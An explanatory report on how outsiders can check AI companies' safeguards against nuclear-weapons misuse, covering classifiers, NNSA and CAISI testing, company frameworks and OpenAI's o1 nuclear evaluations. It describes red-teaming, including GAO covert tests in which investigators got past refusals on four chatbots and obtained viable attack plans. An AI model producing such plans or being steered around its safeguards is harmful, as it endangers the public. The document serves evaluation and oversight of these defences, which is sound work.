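# Independent verification of AI companies' safeguards against misuse for nuclear weapons

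## What the safeguards are and who can check them

AI companies forbid people to use their models for building nuclear weapons, and they say they have protections to stop anyone who tries. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim because the evidence is split between the company and the US government, and the public sees neither part. The company controls the model, its filters and the records of what users typed. The government controls the nuclear secrets that a tester needs to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless or mistaken one.

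Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile and for countering proliferation. Anthropic says the technical work was easier than agreeing on whether the filter worked, because NNSA had to keep information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Catherine Murphy, in *Two Black Boxes*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, says AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to build a shared literacy.

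The word "safeguards" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Nuclear specialists use it for inspections of nuclear material, while AI companies use it for any measure that stops a model from helping with a prohibited purpose. The safeguards that need checking here are the AI companies' measures.

### What information can contribute to a weapon

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), a working design, and the engineering to turn that design into a device. Information matters to all three, but much more to some than to others.

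Chatbot safeguards matter least for fissile material. Making it takes industrial plant, money and years, and a chatbot can't replace the plant, though its advice might help someone plan one or shop for parts. A weapon design is information, so keeping it secret is a real barrier. Engineering lies in between, because written advice can save a team from mistakes, but much of the skill comes from practice with equipment that few people have.

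Much of the information is also old. A WIRED article excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* notes that the original nuclear science dates back some 80 years, while much about America's most advanced weapons remains Top Secret. So a model that explains fission correctly has probably added nothing to what a library offers. The relevant measure is uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get from other available sources. A company's claim that its model cannot help a person build a bomb may be true simply because the person has no plutonium, rather than because of the safeguards.

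### The layers of protection

A company can apply safeguards at several points, from choosing training text to closing a user's account. Outsiders can observe some of these safeguards much more fully than others.

| Layer | What the company does | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Removes documents on dangerous subjects before the model learns from them | Gaps in the model's knowledge, but not their cause |
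| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline certain requests | The refusals, and the requests that get past them |
| Classifiers | Runs separate AI systems that label prompts and answers, then block or flag them | A blocked answer; nothing at all if the classifier only flags |
| Monitoring | Reviews flagged conversations and looks for patterns across them | Nothing, unless the company publishes results |
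| Account action | Warns, suspends or bans the user | The suspension, but not the users whom the company missed |

Filtering and refusal training change the model itself. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans are services around the model, and they protect only as long as the company runs it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it without those services and retrain it to stop refusing. The only protection left is then that the model lacks the material filtered out of its training data, unless the user adds it back with further training. US government testing does not make up for the lost safeguards. According to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, officials told developers in August 2026 that they would not put open-weight models through the government's voluntary tests, which in any case concern hacking.

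Classifiers, too, can do different jobs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to detect and prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The nuclear classifier that the company built with NNSA labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. In August 2025, Anthropic was running it experimentally on a percentage of Claude traffic. A reviewer has to ask what happens after the classifier labels a conversation. If the system only flags it, the user may already have the answer, and the safeguard then depends on how soon someone reviews the conversation and what they do about the account. Anthropic also puts flagged exchanges through hierarchical summarization, which analyzes several together to provide context that a single exchange lacks. This helps to clear innocent users, but it doesn't cover traffic that the classifier never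 saw.

### Testing the capability and testing the safeguards

To a user, a model that refuses to give information may look much the same as one that lacks it. Distinguishing between them requires two different tests.

A capability test measures how much help the model could give without safeguards, so the testers need a version with them reduced or removed. A safeguard test checks whether people can get that help from the product customers use, with every layer of safeguards switched on.

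If a public chatbot refuses to answer a hundred nuclear questions from testers, its safeguards may have worked, or the model may have had no dangerous knowledge to reveal. In the second case, the refusals are poor evidence of how the same filters would perform on a more knowledgeable model. Testers can check for this by putting the questions to the model without its safeguards. They may also have been less inventive than a determined adversary would be. Ruling out that a better attacker would succeed is harder, and takes skilled people, time and inside knowledge of the defences.

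The opposite mistake is to treat an alarming result from a model stripped of its safeguards as a finding about the public product. A reassuring capability result holds only for the version the testers had, with the tools it had at the time.

Some companies give government testers what both tests require. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave two government institutes models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, documents on the architecture of the defences, records of known vulnerabilities, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. It also supplied "helpful-only" variants, models without the usual tendency to refuse, which let testers measure capability and score how harmful an answer would be. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google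 DeepMind*, an announcement of May 2026, states that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Because "frequently" allows for exceptions, a reviewer should find out which configuration the testers had for each published result.

### The public bodies

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has the expertise to recognize a dangerous answer. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* describes it as a semi-autonomous agency in charge of maintaining the nuclear stockpile, and its counterproliferation staff have a direct interest in what a chatbot might tell someone trying to build a nuclear weapon. NNSA began red teaming Claude in April 2024, which means its staff deliberately tried to get prohibited help from the model. However, the agency has no general duty to tell the public what it finds.

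Much of the technical knowledge is in the Energy Department's national laboratories, above all Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Laboratory staff worked on Anthropic's nuclear classifier. The laboratories are also customers of the AI industry, so a laboratory scientist who assesses a model may be assessing a supplier's product. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported in early 2025 that OpenAI would give about 15,000 scientists associated with the laboratories access to its models, and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review some of the uses.

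The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial models for the US Commerce Department. It is part of NIST, the department's standards institute, and is the industry's main government contact for such testing. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. By autumn 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

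It is hard to tell how much of this concerns nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware lists the center's core subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry benchmark, the first from a CAISSI partnership. But the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Nuclear knowledge would presumably enter a CAISI evaluation this way.

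The center is also small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

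The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does the same kind of work for its own government. Both institutes attacked several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic credits them with finding weaknesses before and after release. They would bring skill at breaking AI defences to a nuclear check, but for knowledge of weapons they would have to rely on people with access to Restricted Data, the US legal category for secret information on weapon design and special nuclear material.

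### First-, second- and third-party review

Reviews differ in what the reviewer stands to gain or lose. In a first-party review, the company checks its own safeguards. In a second-party review, a partner or customer checks them. In a third-party review, they are checked by a body that neither built them nor has a stake in the result.

By this measure, NNSA's role in the nuclear classifier is second-party. NNSA supplied the risk indicators, a list of topics and technical details that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones. Anthropic built the classifier from that list, and NNSA then confirmed that its labels matched expectations. This confirmation is valuable because few others could give it, but it comes from a co-developer. CAISI and UK AISI are more independent because they attack defences they did not design. They still need the company's consent for access, and a government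 can have its own interest in the reputation of its national industry.

A clear example of third-party review can be found only outside the nuclear field. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the developers did not know about the tests. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators met some resistance on all four platforms and got past it on each, in tests about explosives and the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO accepted Anthropic's objection that there were too few trials for statistical significance. The result therefore shows that the defences could fail, but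 not how often they do.

GAO could also ask outside experts whether the plans would work. For nuclear weapons, most people who could answer that question hold clearances and work for the government or its laboratories. The central difficulty in independent verification is that reviewers who know enough to judge the safeguards tend to be the AI companies' partners.

Government involvement doesn't guarantee independent verification either. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it.

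### Chronology, April 2024 to November 2026

- April 2024: NNSA starts testing Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute, Axios reports.
- October 2024: President Biden calls on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.
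- November 2024: Anthropic makes the NNSA tests public through Axios but withholds the findings.
- January 2025: OpenAI announces its partnership with the national laboratories.
- June 2025: The Trump administration renames the AI Safety Institute as CAISI.
- 21 August 2025: Anthropic announces the nuclear classifier, already running on what Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) calls a limited amount of traffic.
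- 12 September 2025: Anthropic describes the tests of its safeguards by CAISI and UK AISI.
- By 6 March 2026: President Trump has ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Energy Department is reviewing its contracts with the company, as Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.
- May 2026: CAISI signs agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST describes its earlier partnerships as renegotiated.
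- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs the order on classified assessment of hacking abilities.
- 30 June 2026: The Office of Senator Budd (2026) publishes his letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI must stop publishing its findings.
- August 2026: The White House completes its voluntary testing framework and keeps it confidential; companies need not even say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
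- 27 August and 25 September 2026: One federal court sides with Anthropic against the wider federal restrictions, and another upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports.
- 8 November 2026: AP reports that CAISI, now CAISSI, has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has received a request to report informally to the White House.
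- 18 November 2026: GAO releases its covert tests to the public.

### The order of a check

To check a company's claim about its safeguards against nuclear misuse, a reviewer first states the claim precisely enough that evidence could disprove it, including whom the safeguards are meant to stop. The reviewer next tests the model without its safeguards, to learn how much the filters must block, and then tests the filters. Both tests soon involve classified information, so the reviewer must settle who may see what and how much of the results can be published. This limits who can do the review, so it makes sense to compare possible reviewers' independence only once those restrictions are settled. Audit laws and companies' voluntary commitments determine what access the chosen reviewer can demand and what the company can refuse. Once all this is known, one can judge whether a measure reduces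 the risk or mainly improves the company's reputation, and what further evidence would resolve the remaining questions.

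## Stating the claim and the threat

A reviewer cannot check the claim "our model will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon" as it stands, because it doesn't specify who the users are or what they could do without the model. A company may mean that the model gives no meaningful uplift, that it could give some but the safeguards stop it, or that staff would notice anyone who misused it. Any of these can be false while the others are true, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

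### What would prove each claim false

The claim of no meaningful uplift is about the model with its safeguards off. It is false if people who have the model get measurably further on a weapons-related task than similar people who don't. The most direct evidence therefore comes from an uplift trial, which compares two such groups.

Any such comparison needs a baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 measures success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, the year the company first published its policy on catastrophic risk. A fixed date keeps the standard from drifting as each model replaces a slightly weaker one. But it doesn't show whether Claude adds anything to what a person could get today from a rival's chatbot or a downloaded open-weight model. A company could pass on one baseline and fail on the other, so the claim has to specify which it uses.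 It also has to quantify "meaningful", for example in months saved, serious errors avoided, or years of training a team could skip.

The task should be long as well, because short tests can mislead about how useful a model is over a whole project. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example from harmless protein research. Opus 5 had roughly matched another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, on automated biology tests. Anthropic then asked both to plan and run a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while an early version of Opus 5 produced 17 in one of its two runs and none in the other. The experiment was very small, but someone who had seen only the test scores would have expected the two models to perform about equally well.

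The claim that safeguards stop the uplift is about the product customers use. It is false if an attacker with a stated level of skill and amount of time gets help from the protected product that the unprotected model could give. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's parameters. A nuclear claim could borrow this wording because it specifies both who the attackers are and how they could get help. The claim should cover theft because a thief can run the model without the filters.

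The claim must also list the users it covers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Even if the filters worked well everywhere else, a general claim that the safeguards stop misuse would have been false for these users, and a test of the public product would have missed the gap.

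The published evidence for the nuclear classifier is narrower still. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic test cases from them. Tests on these cases can show whether the classifier recognises a worrying prompt, but a reviewer would need other evidence to conclude that it stops a determined person.

The claim that misuse would be noticed depends on who notices, how soon, and what they do next. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes a 154-page report in which Anthropic presented real cases of scientific researchers using its models for that purpose. Cases like these prove that monitoring catches some people, but they can't be used to estimate how many it misses, because nobody knows who went undetected. To estimate that, testers would have to run realistic test accounts without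 warning the monitoring team, and count how many the team found and how long it took.

Fast detection may matter less for nuclear weapons than in some other fields. A weapons project takes years, so the authorities might still be able to act on a warning that came a week late. Anthropic gives detection a substantial role in its standard for chemical and biological weapons. It accepts restrictions on the model "and/or" quick detection and action, provided that the developer can make a strong case that the measures will be hard for attackers to evade. Under that wording, a company could let some dangerous answers through and still meet the standard.

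### Whom the safeguards should stop

The same model can be useless to one person and valuable to another, so each claim needs an actor.

A state programme has scientists, money and possibly a source of fissile material. It doesn't need a chatbot to explain physics, but it might gain from faster calculations, help with faults, or a substitute for specialists it lacks. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold that would require stronger protection for a model that could substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programmes. Judging whether a model has reached that threshold is difficult. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic admits that it has a limited understanding of the threat actors and the relevant capabilities, partly because it cannot access the information. It was writing about state biological programmes, but a private company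 is unlikely to know more about foreign nuclear ones.

States can also bypass the product by running open-weight models on their own computers or trying to steal a better model. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-controlled insiders from the threats that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard must withstand. ASL-3 is the set of protections on its stronger models. The company argued that the danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. The exclusion is reasonable for a threat from ordinary users, but it means the ASL-3 standard is not a commitment to withstand a state with an agent inside the company.

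A non-state group may have money and a few trained people but no industrial plant, so it would have to steal or buy its nuclear material. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had funds and university-trained scientists, and explored nuclear weapons before turning to the nerve agent it used in Tokyo in 1995. For a group like this, the important question is whether a model can replace a specialist who will not join. Anthropic already uses a test of this kind for novel chemical and biological weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading experts. A nuclear reviewer could adopt this test because nothing in it is specific to biology.

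Companies most often have a lone user in mind, although this is the person least likely to succeed in building a nuclear weapon. According to the Opus 4.6 card, a model reaches Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create, obtain and deploy a weapon. It is almost impossible for a model to reach that threshold for nuclear weapons, because such users have no fissile material, whatever the model explains.

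The solution is to set the endpoint earlier, at a stage where information matters. A testable claim might compare two similar teams of five science graduates with no weapons experience, each given six months. One team would use this version of the model without its safeguards, and the other would use search engines and the open-weight models of the same date. The claim would be that the first team gets no closer than the second to a design that experts would call credible. These numbers are illustrative, and the government might have to classify the result, but both sides would know beforehand what would count against the claim. The company could then make separate claims about the product with its safeguards in place and about how soon its staff would spot such a team.

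### Whether a model can help without secret data

Some critics think this effort rests on a mistaken premise. As far as the public knows, nobody trained Claude on classified weapons information. If a model can only repeat what it learned in training, Claude cannot reveal classified information, and the filter has nothing to block.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, takes roughly this view. Her argument appears with two others in a WIRED article, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* (Gault, 2025). She considers it unsubstantiated that nuclear capability would emerge in a model without further training. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of the article, she reasons that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never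 had access to nuclear secrets. She also calls the project security theatre, a charge that concerns both the company's motives and what the measure achieves, and needs separate treatment.

Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, told Gault that a model might be useful for synthesising information scattered across the open literature. On this view, a model could be dangerous without access to any secret document, because a hundred published papers may each be harmless and still add up to something that would take a person years to assemble. Anthropic replied that it was preparing for future models. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* likewise links the need for vigilance to models' growing capability, and does not assert that Claude can already help anyone build a weapon.

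Khlaaf and Stephenson disagree less than they seem to, because she is asking for evidence that a dangerous capability exists and he is describing how one could arise. Anthropic's position is harder to test than either of theirs because it is a prediction about later models, which no result from a present model can refute. To make it testable, the company would have to say which capability would make the filter necessary and then test every major release for it.

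The Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964 at the US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tested whether competent outsiders could design a nuclear weapon from public information. The laboratory gave the task to young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience or access to secrets. Three took part in all, and by 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

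This experiment counts against the strongest version of Khlaaf's argument. If three people could get that far with the open literature of the 1960s, a model is not harmless merely because it lacks classified data. But these physicists did it without AI, so a state with competent scientists may gain little from a chatbot at this stage. AI would provide uplift only if it let less qualified people do the same, or let similar people do it much faster.

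The experiment's limits are just as important. The physicists produced a design on paper, which nobody built, and they did not have to find fissile material. They had proper training and about three years to work at a weapons laboratory. When they described an experiment they wanted to run, experienced staff told them the likely result. A real group would have to run the experiment itself, and a language model's prediction of the result could easily be wrong.

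Much of what such a group would lack is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists who interviewed American weapons designers, argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on it so heavily that the ability to build them could partly disappear if the experienced people retired without successors. They pointed out that countries with good information about earlier designs still had to work hard to reproduce them. The Soviet Union, for instance, had detailed intelligence from inside the Manhattan Project but did not test a bomb until 1949. Producing the plutonium took up much of that time, so the case is not a clean test of tacit knowledge, but it does illustrate how little use a design is without the material.

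It is unclear how far a chatbot can make up for missing practical skill. On biology, Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally consider tacit knowledge important, though some think people overstate it as a barrier. The company says it does not know how well uplift in a trial carries over to the real world.

Its recent trials are the nearest available evidence on Stephenson's idea, although all of them concern biology:

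- For Opus 4.5, in November 2025, experts with the model scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models. Their protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail.
- For Opus 4.6, people with the model did about twice as well on a creative biology task as people without it. Expert judges did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.
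- In a second Opus 4.6 trial, on virology protocols, the groups with the model made significantly fewer critical mistakes.

The expert testers' comments on Opus 4.6 are more revealing than the scores. Anthropic reports that they found the model a capable force multiplier for bringing together literature and brainstorming, but not consistently useful for novel problems. Stephenson was worried about the first ability. The testers also noticed that the model offered plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. Someone who knows the field can discard the bad ideas that a novice may spend a year on. So a model like this may help trained people more than the undergraduate described in the company's threshold.

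Applying these results directly to nuclear weapons would be rash. Biologists publish many of their practical methods, but governments have kept the corresponding nuclear details secret for eighty years, and a model can't draw on unpublished papers. The biology trials also assessed plans and protocols, which depend mostly on information. The main obstacle for a nuclear project would come later, in obtaining the material and manufacturing the weapon.

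Khlaaf is right that nobody has publicly shown that a general-purpose model gives nuclear uplift. But she infers too much from the lack of secret data, because open sources were enough for a credible design in 1967 and current models are good at assembling information from them. Uplift is most likely in design and engineering work by a group with some training. The shortage of material does more than any filter to stop a lone user from building a weapon, and a model may have little to offer an advanced state. A company that wants to claim its safeguards matter should therefore test them against the trained group, which is harder to stop than a lone user and more likely to benefit than an advanced state.

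### Nuclear risk in company frameworks

A reviewer would expect to find the claim in the company's safety framework, which sets out the risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks differ a good deal in how they treat nuclear weapons. Several group them with chemical, biological and radiological weapons in a combined category known as CBRN.

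| Company and document | Treatment of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (2026) | No nuclear threshold; the weapons thresholds are chemical and biological |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Covers nuclear and radiological threats |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | A research category, without a threshold that triggers safeguards |
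| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (2025) | Part of a combined CBRN threshold |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Part of a combined CBRN category |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025) | Part of a combined CBRN threshold |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | No nuclear threshold; covers chemical and biological weapons and hacking |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Part of a general concern with weapons of mass destruction; its benchmarks are for biology, chemistry and hacking |

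Companies revise these documents often, sometimes several times a year, so a reviewer should use the version in force when the company released the model.

OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if the company considers it plausible, measurable and severe, among other conditions. Tracked risks have thresholds, and a model that reaches one must have certain safeguards. The first version, from December 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Version 2 tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate group that OpenAI says it will study. OpenAI still forbids nuclear misuse under version 2, but no test result on nuclear weapons would by itself require it to strengthen a model's safeguards.

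Anthropic made a similar change later, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each have a short section on radiological and nuclear risks. The Opus 5 card of July 2026 lists no such section, and its weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons.

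That policy gives no reason for dropping nuclear weapons. The closest it comes is a general statement that Anthropic wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks "we prioritize most" and will deal with additional legal requirements in separate documents. The company's public notes on later versions, up to 3.3 in May 2026, don't mention the matter either. The Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities had earlier written that it made biological weapons a major initial focus because of the potential consequences. This makes the decision easier to understand, but Anthropic offered it as a reason for starting with biology, not for removing nuclear thresholds.

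Anthropic still addresses nuclear risk in its published Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its legal duties in California and under the European Union's code of practice for AI. The framework covers nuclear and radiological threats and has a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. A reviewer who read only the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had stopped assessing nuclear risk. Moving the subject out of that policy still disadvantages outsiders, because Anthropic's regular Risk Reports, where it has to argue publicly that its safeguards are adequate, follow the policy's thresholds. *Anthropic Risk Report*, from the newsletter thezvi, describes the August 2026 edition as dealing with autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

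One part of the newer policy could still apply to a state weapons programme. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it gives weapons development as an example of a field where this would be dangerous. But for now it tests only whether models can speed up AI research, so its tests could miss a model that was much better at weapons physics than at AI research.

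The combined CBRN categories at other companies have a different weakness, which Anthropic's older cards illustrate. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for uplifting state CBRN programmes, but the evidence it published was about biology. It ran no nuclear tests of its own and relied on NNSA, which gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic doesn't publish NNSA's results. Those results may well have been reassuring, but readers of the card could not tell, and might easily take the biological evidence as support for a conclusion about all four types of weapon.

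Biology also seems to be driving what companies do. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists after a meeting of more than 100 experts in April 2026, cites a report that several leading developers had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out helping novices with chemical or biological weapons. If a company groups nuclear weapons with other weapons in one category, the reviewer should ask for the nuclear finding on its own, along with the actor and baseline the company used. A company with no nuclear threshold may never have made a claim precise enough to check, so the reviewer will have to get one in writing before testing starts.

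## Testing what the model knows about nuclear weapons

Once the company has put its claim in writing, a reviewer can test the model without its safeguards. Little has been published about such tests for nuclear weapons. NNSA's staff could draw on nuclear secrets when they questioned Claude, but their findings are unpublished. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) gives questions, scores and ratings for a model released that December, but OpenAI's testers had no access to nuclear secrets.

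### Preparing the test

Developers save many versions of a model during training, each with different strengths, so the tester first has to choose which to use. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested several, including "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, and used the highest score any version reached on each automated biology test. Using the highest score would also suit a nuclear test, because the aim is to find the most the model can do. Expert sessions take longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier helpful-only version and used the automated scores to argue that the released model performed equally well. A reviewer should ask for this comparison whenever the experts worked with a different version from the one released.

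A question about a classified subject can itself reveal a secret, so the tester can't type it into a public chatbot whose logs the company's staff might read. Asking such questions requires a copy of the model on computers approved for classified information. Without one, the test has to be limited to unclassified material, and the results should list the steps of weapons development it left out.

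The questions should match the claim being tested. If it is about a team of science graduates working on a design, they should cover the stages where such a team would probably get stuck. Multiple-choice questions cost little and are easy to repeat on every new version, but they mostly measure recall. Open-ended tasks, such as finding the fault in a plan, are closer to the help a weapons team would want, though experts have to grade them. Some of the material should be unpublished, in case the model saw the answers in training. Anthropic used unpublished data from a biotechnology company for this reason in two biology tests of Opus 5.

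Experts then question the model freely. If an answer is vague, they can rephrase the question, correct a mistake and ask for the next step, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow.

The answers mean little until someone compares them with what the same people could find elsewhere. The system card for GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, describes a simple comparison. Red teamers researched a set of questions about weapons proliferation with the model and with ordinary search engines, and finished sooner with the model. Saving time is a form of uplift, but it matters only if research was holding a weapons project back. OpenAI noted that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for proliferation.

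Graders should set the pass mark before seeing any answers, and they shouldn't know which answers came from the model. They also have to decide what a pass would prove. Anthropic separates "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A model that fails a rule-out test almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may lack it too and needs a harder test. Most nuclear knowledge quizzes are at best rule-out tests. To pass a rule-in test, a model must consistently succeed at tasks that would themselves be a cause for concern.

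### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA staff began with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June. Axios reported in November 2024 that they worked in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed no one had used a frontier model in one before. Anthropic had prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. The pilot was to run until February 2025. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still working with NNSA on these evaluations.

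Anthropic's August 2025 announcement dates the partnership to April 2024, but the Opus 4.5 system card says a formal partnership has existed since February 2024. Both dates could be right if the two sides signed an agreement two months before testing started, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

Besides the high-level metrics, NNSA gave Anthropic the risk indicators for the nuclear classifier after about a year of red teaming, in a form that the company's staff could lawfully read. In 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. By August 2025 it was promising to share its approach to the classifier with other AI companies. This would help them build a filter but wouldn't tell them what NNSA had found.

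Anthropic's accounts don't give the number of testers, the hours they spent, the questions they asked or the baseline they used. The most serious omission is whether NNSA had a version of Claude without safeguards. With only the ordinary product, NNSA staff could not have told whether Claude lacked the knowledge or was refusing to share it.

That NNSA later drew up risk indicators is only weak evidence that Claude knew anything of interest. Anthropic says it was preparing for more capable models, and an agency responsible for counterproliferation might want a filter whatever its tests had found. Outsiders can be fairly confident that people with the right knowledge tested two named models in a suitable place, but they have no basis for saying that either model passed.

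### Tests without classified information

OpenAI's testing of o1 shows what a company can do by itself. A senior member of its national security team recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects. The specialists completed a 20-question quiz on the company's risk levels, then questioned a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse requests. They rated each of 42 conversations as Low, Medium, High or Critical risk, and additional experts reviewed any rated High or above. Four conversations were initially rated High, but the reviewers lowered all four ratings, leaving 32 rated Low and 10 rated Medium.

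In OpenAI's framework at the time, Medium meant that a model gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. The specialists therefore judged that almost a quarter of the conversations contained some useful help for experts like them. The released version of o1 refused all the Medium and High prompts, and OpenAI rated it Low. Because that rating depends on the refusals, the ten Medium conversations are better evidence of what o1 could do.

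OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. On 222 questions about nuclear engineering, the released o1 did 20% better than GPT-4o, an earlier model. On 87 harder questions, which required expert and tacit knowledge, it scored 70%.

The second score is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no human score for the nuclear questions, so readers can't tell whether 70% is typical of a specialist or a good student. For a biology test in the same card, OpenAI reports that the median expert scored 57% and a group of experts reached 80% by consensus. Only two of the nuclear questions' nine topics, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are directly about making a bomb. Others include sabotage of power plants and theft of medical radiation sources. With only 87 questions, the margin of error is also about ten percentage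 points either way.

The versions of o1 with and without safeguards scored about the same on the harder questions. Refusal training had evidently left the knowledge in place, so anyone who got past the refusals or stole the model could still use that knowledge.

The main limit of these tests, which OpenAI disclosed, was that they used no US classified information or Restricted Data. OpenAI said this restricted its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Energy Department. It attached the same reservation to its conclusion that the released o1 could not meaningfully assist with nuclear weapons. Other companies that test without classified information could copy this wording.

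The o1 results are out of date, since OpenAI has released many stronger models. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, for a smaller model from January 2025, gives a single Medium rating before safeguards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk combined, so it doesn't show how the model did on nuclear questions. Anyone checking a current OpenAI model needs a nuclear result for that model.

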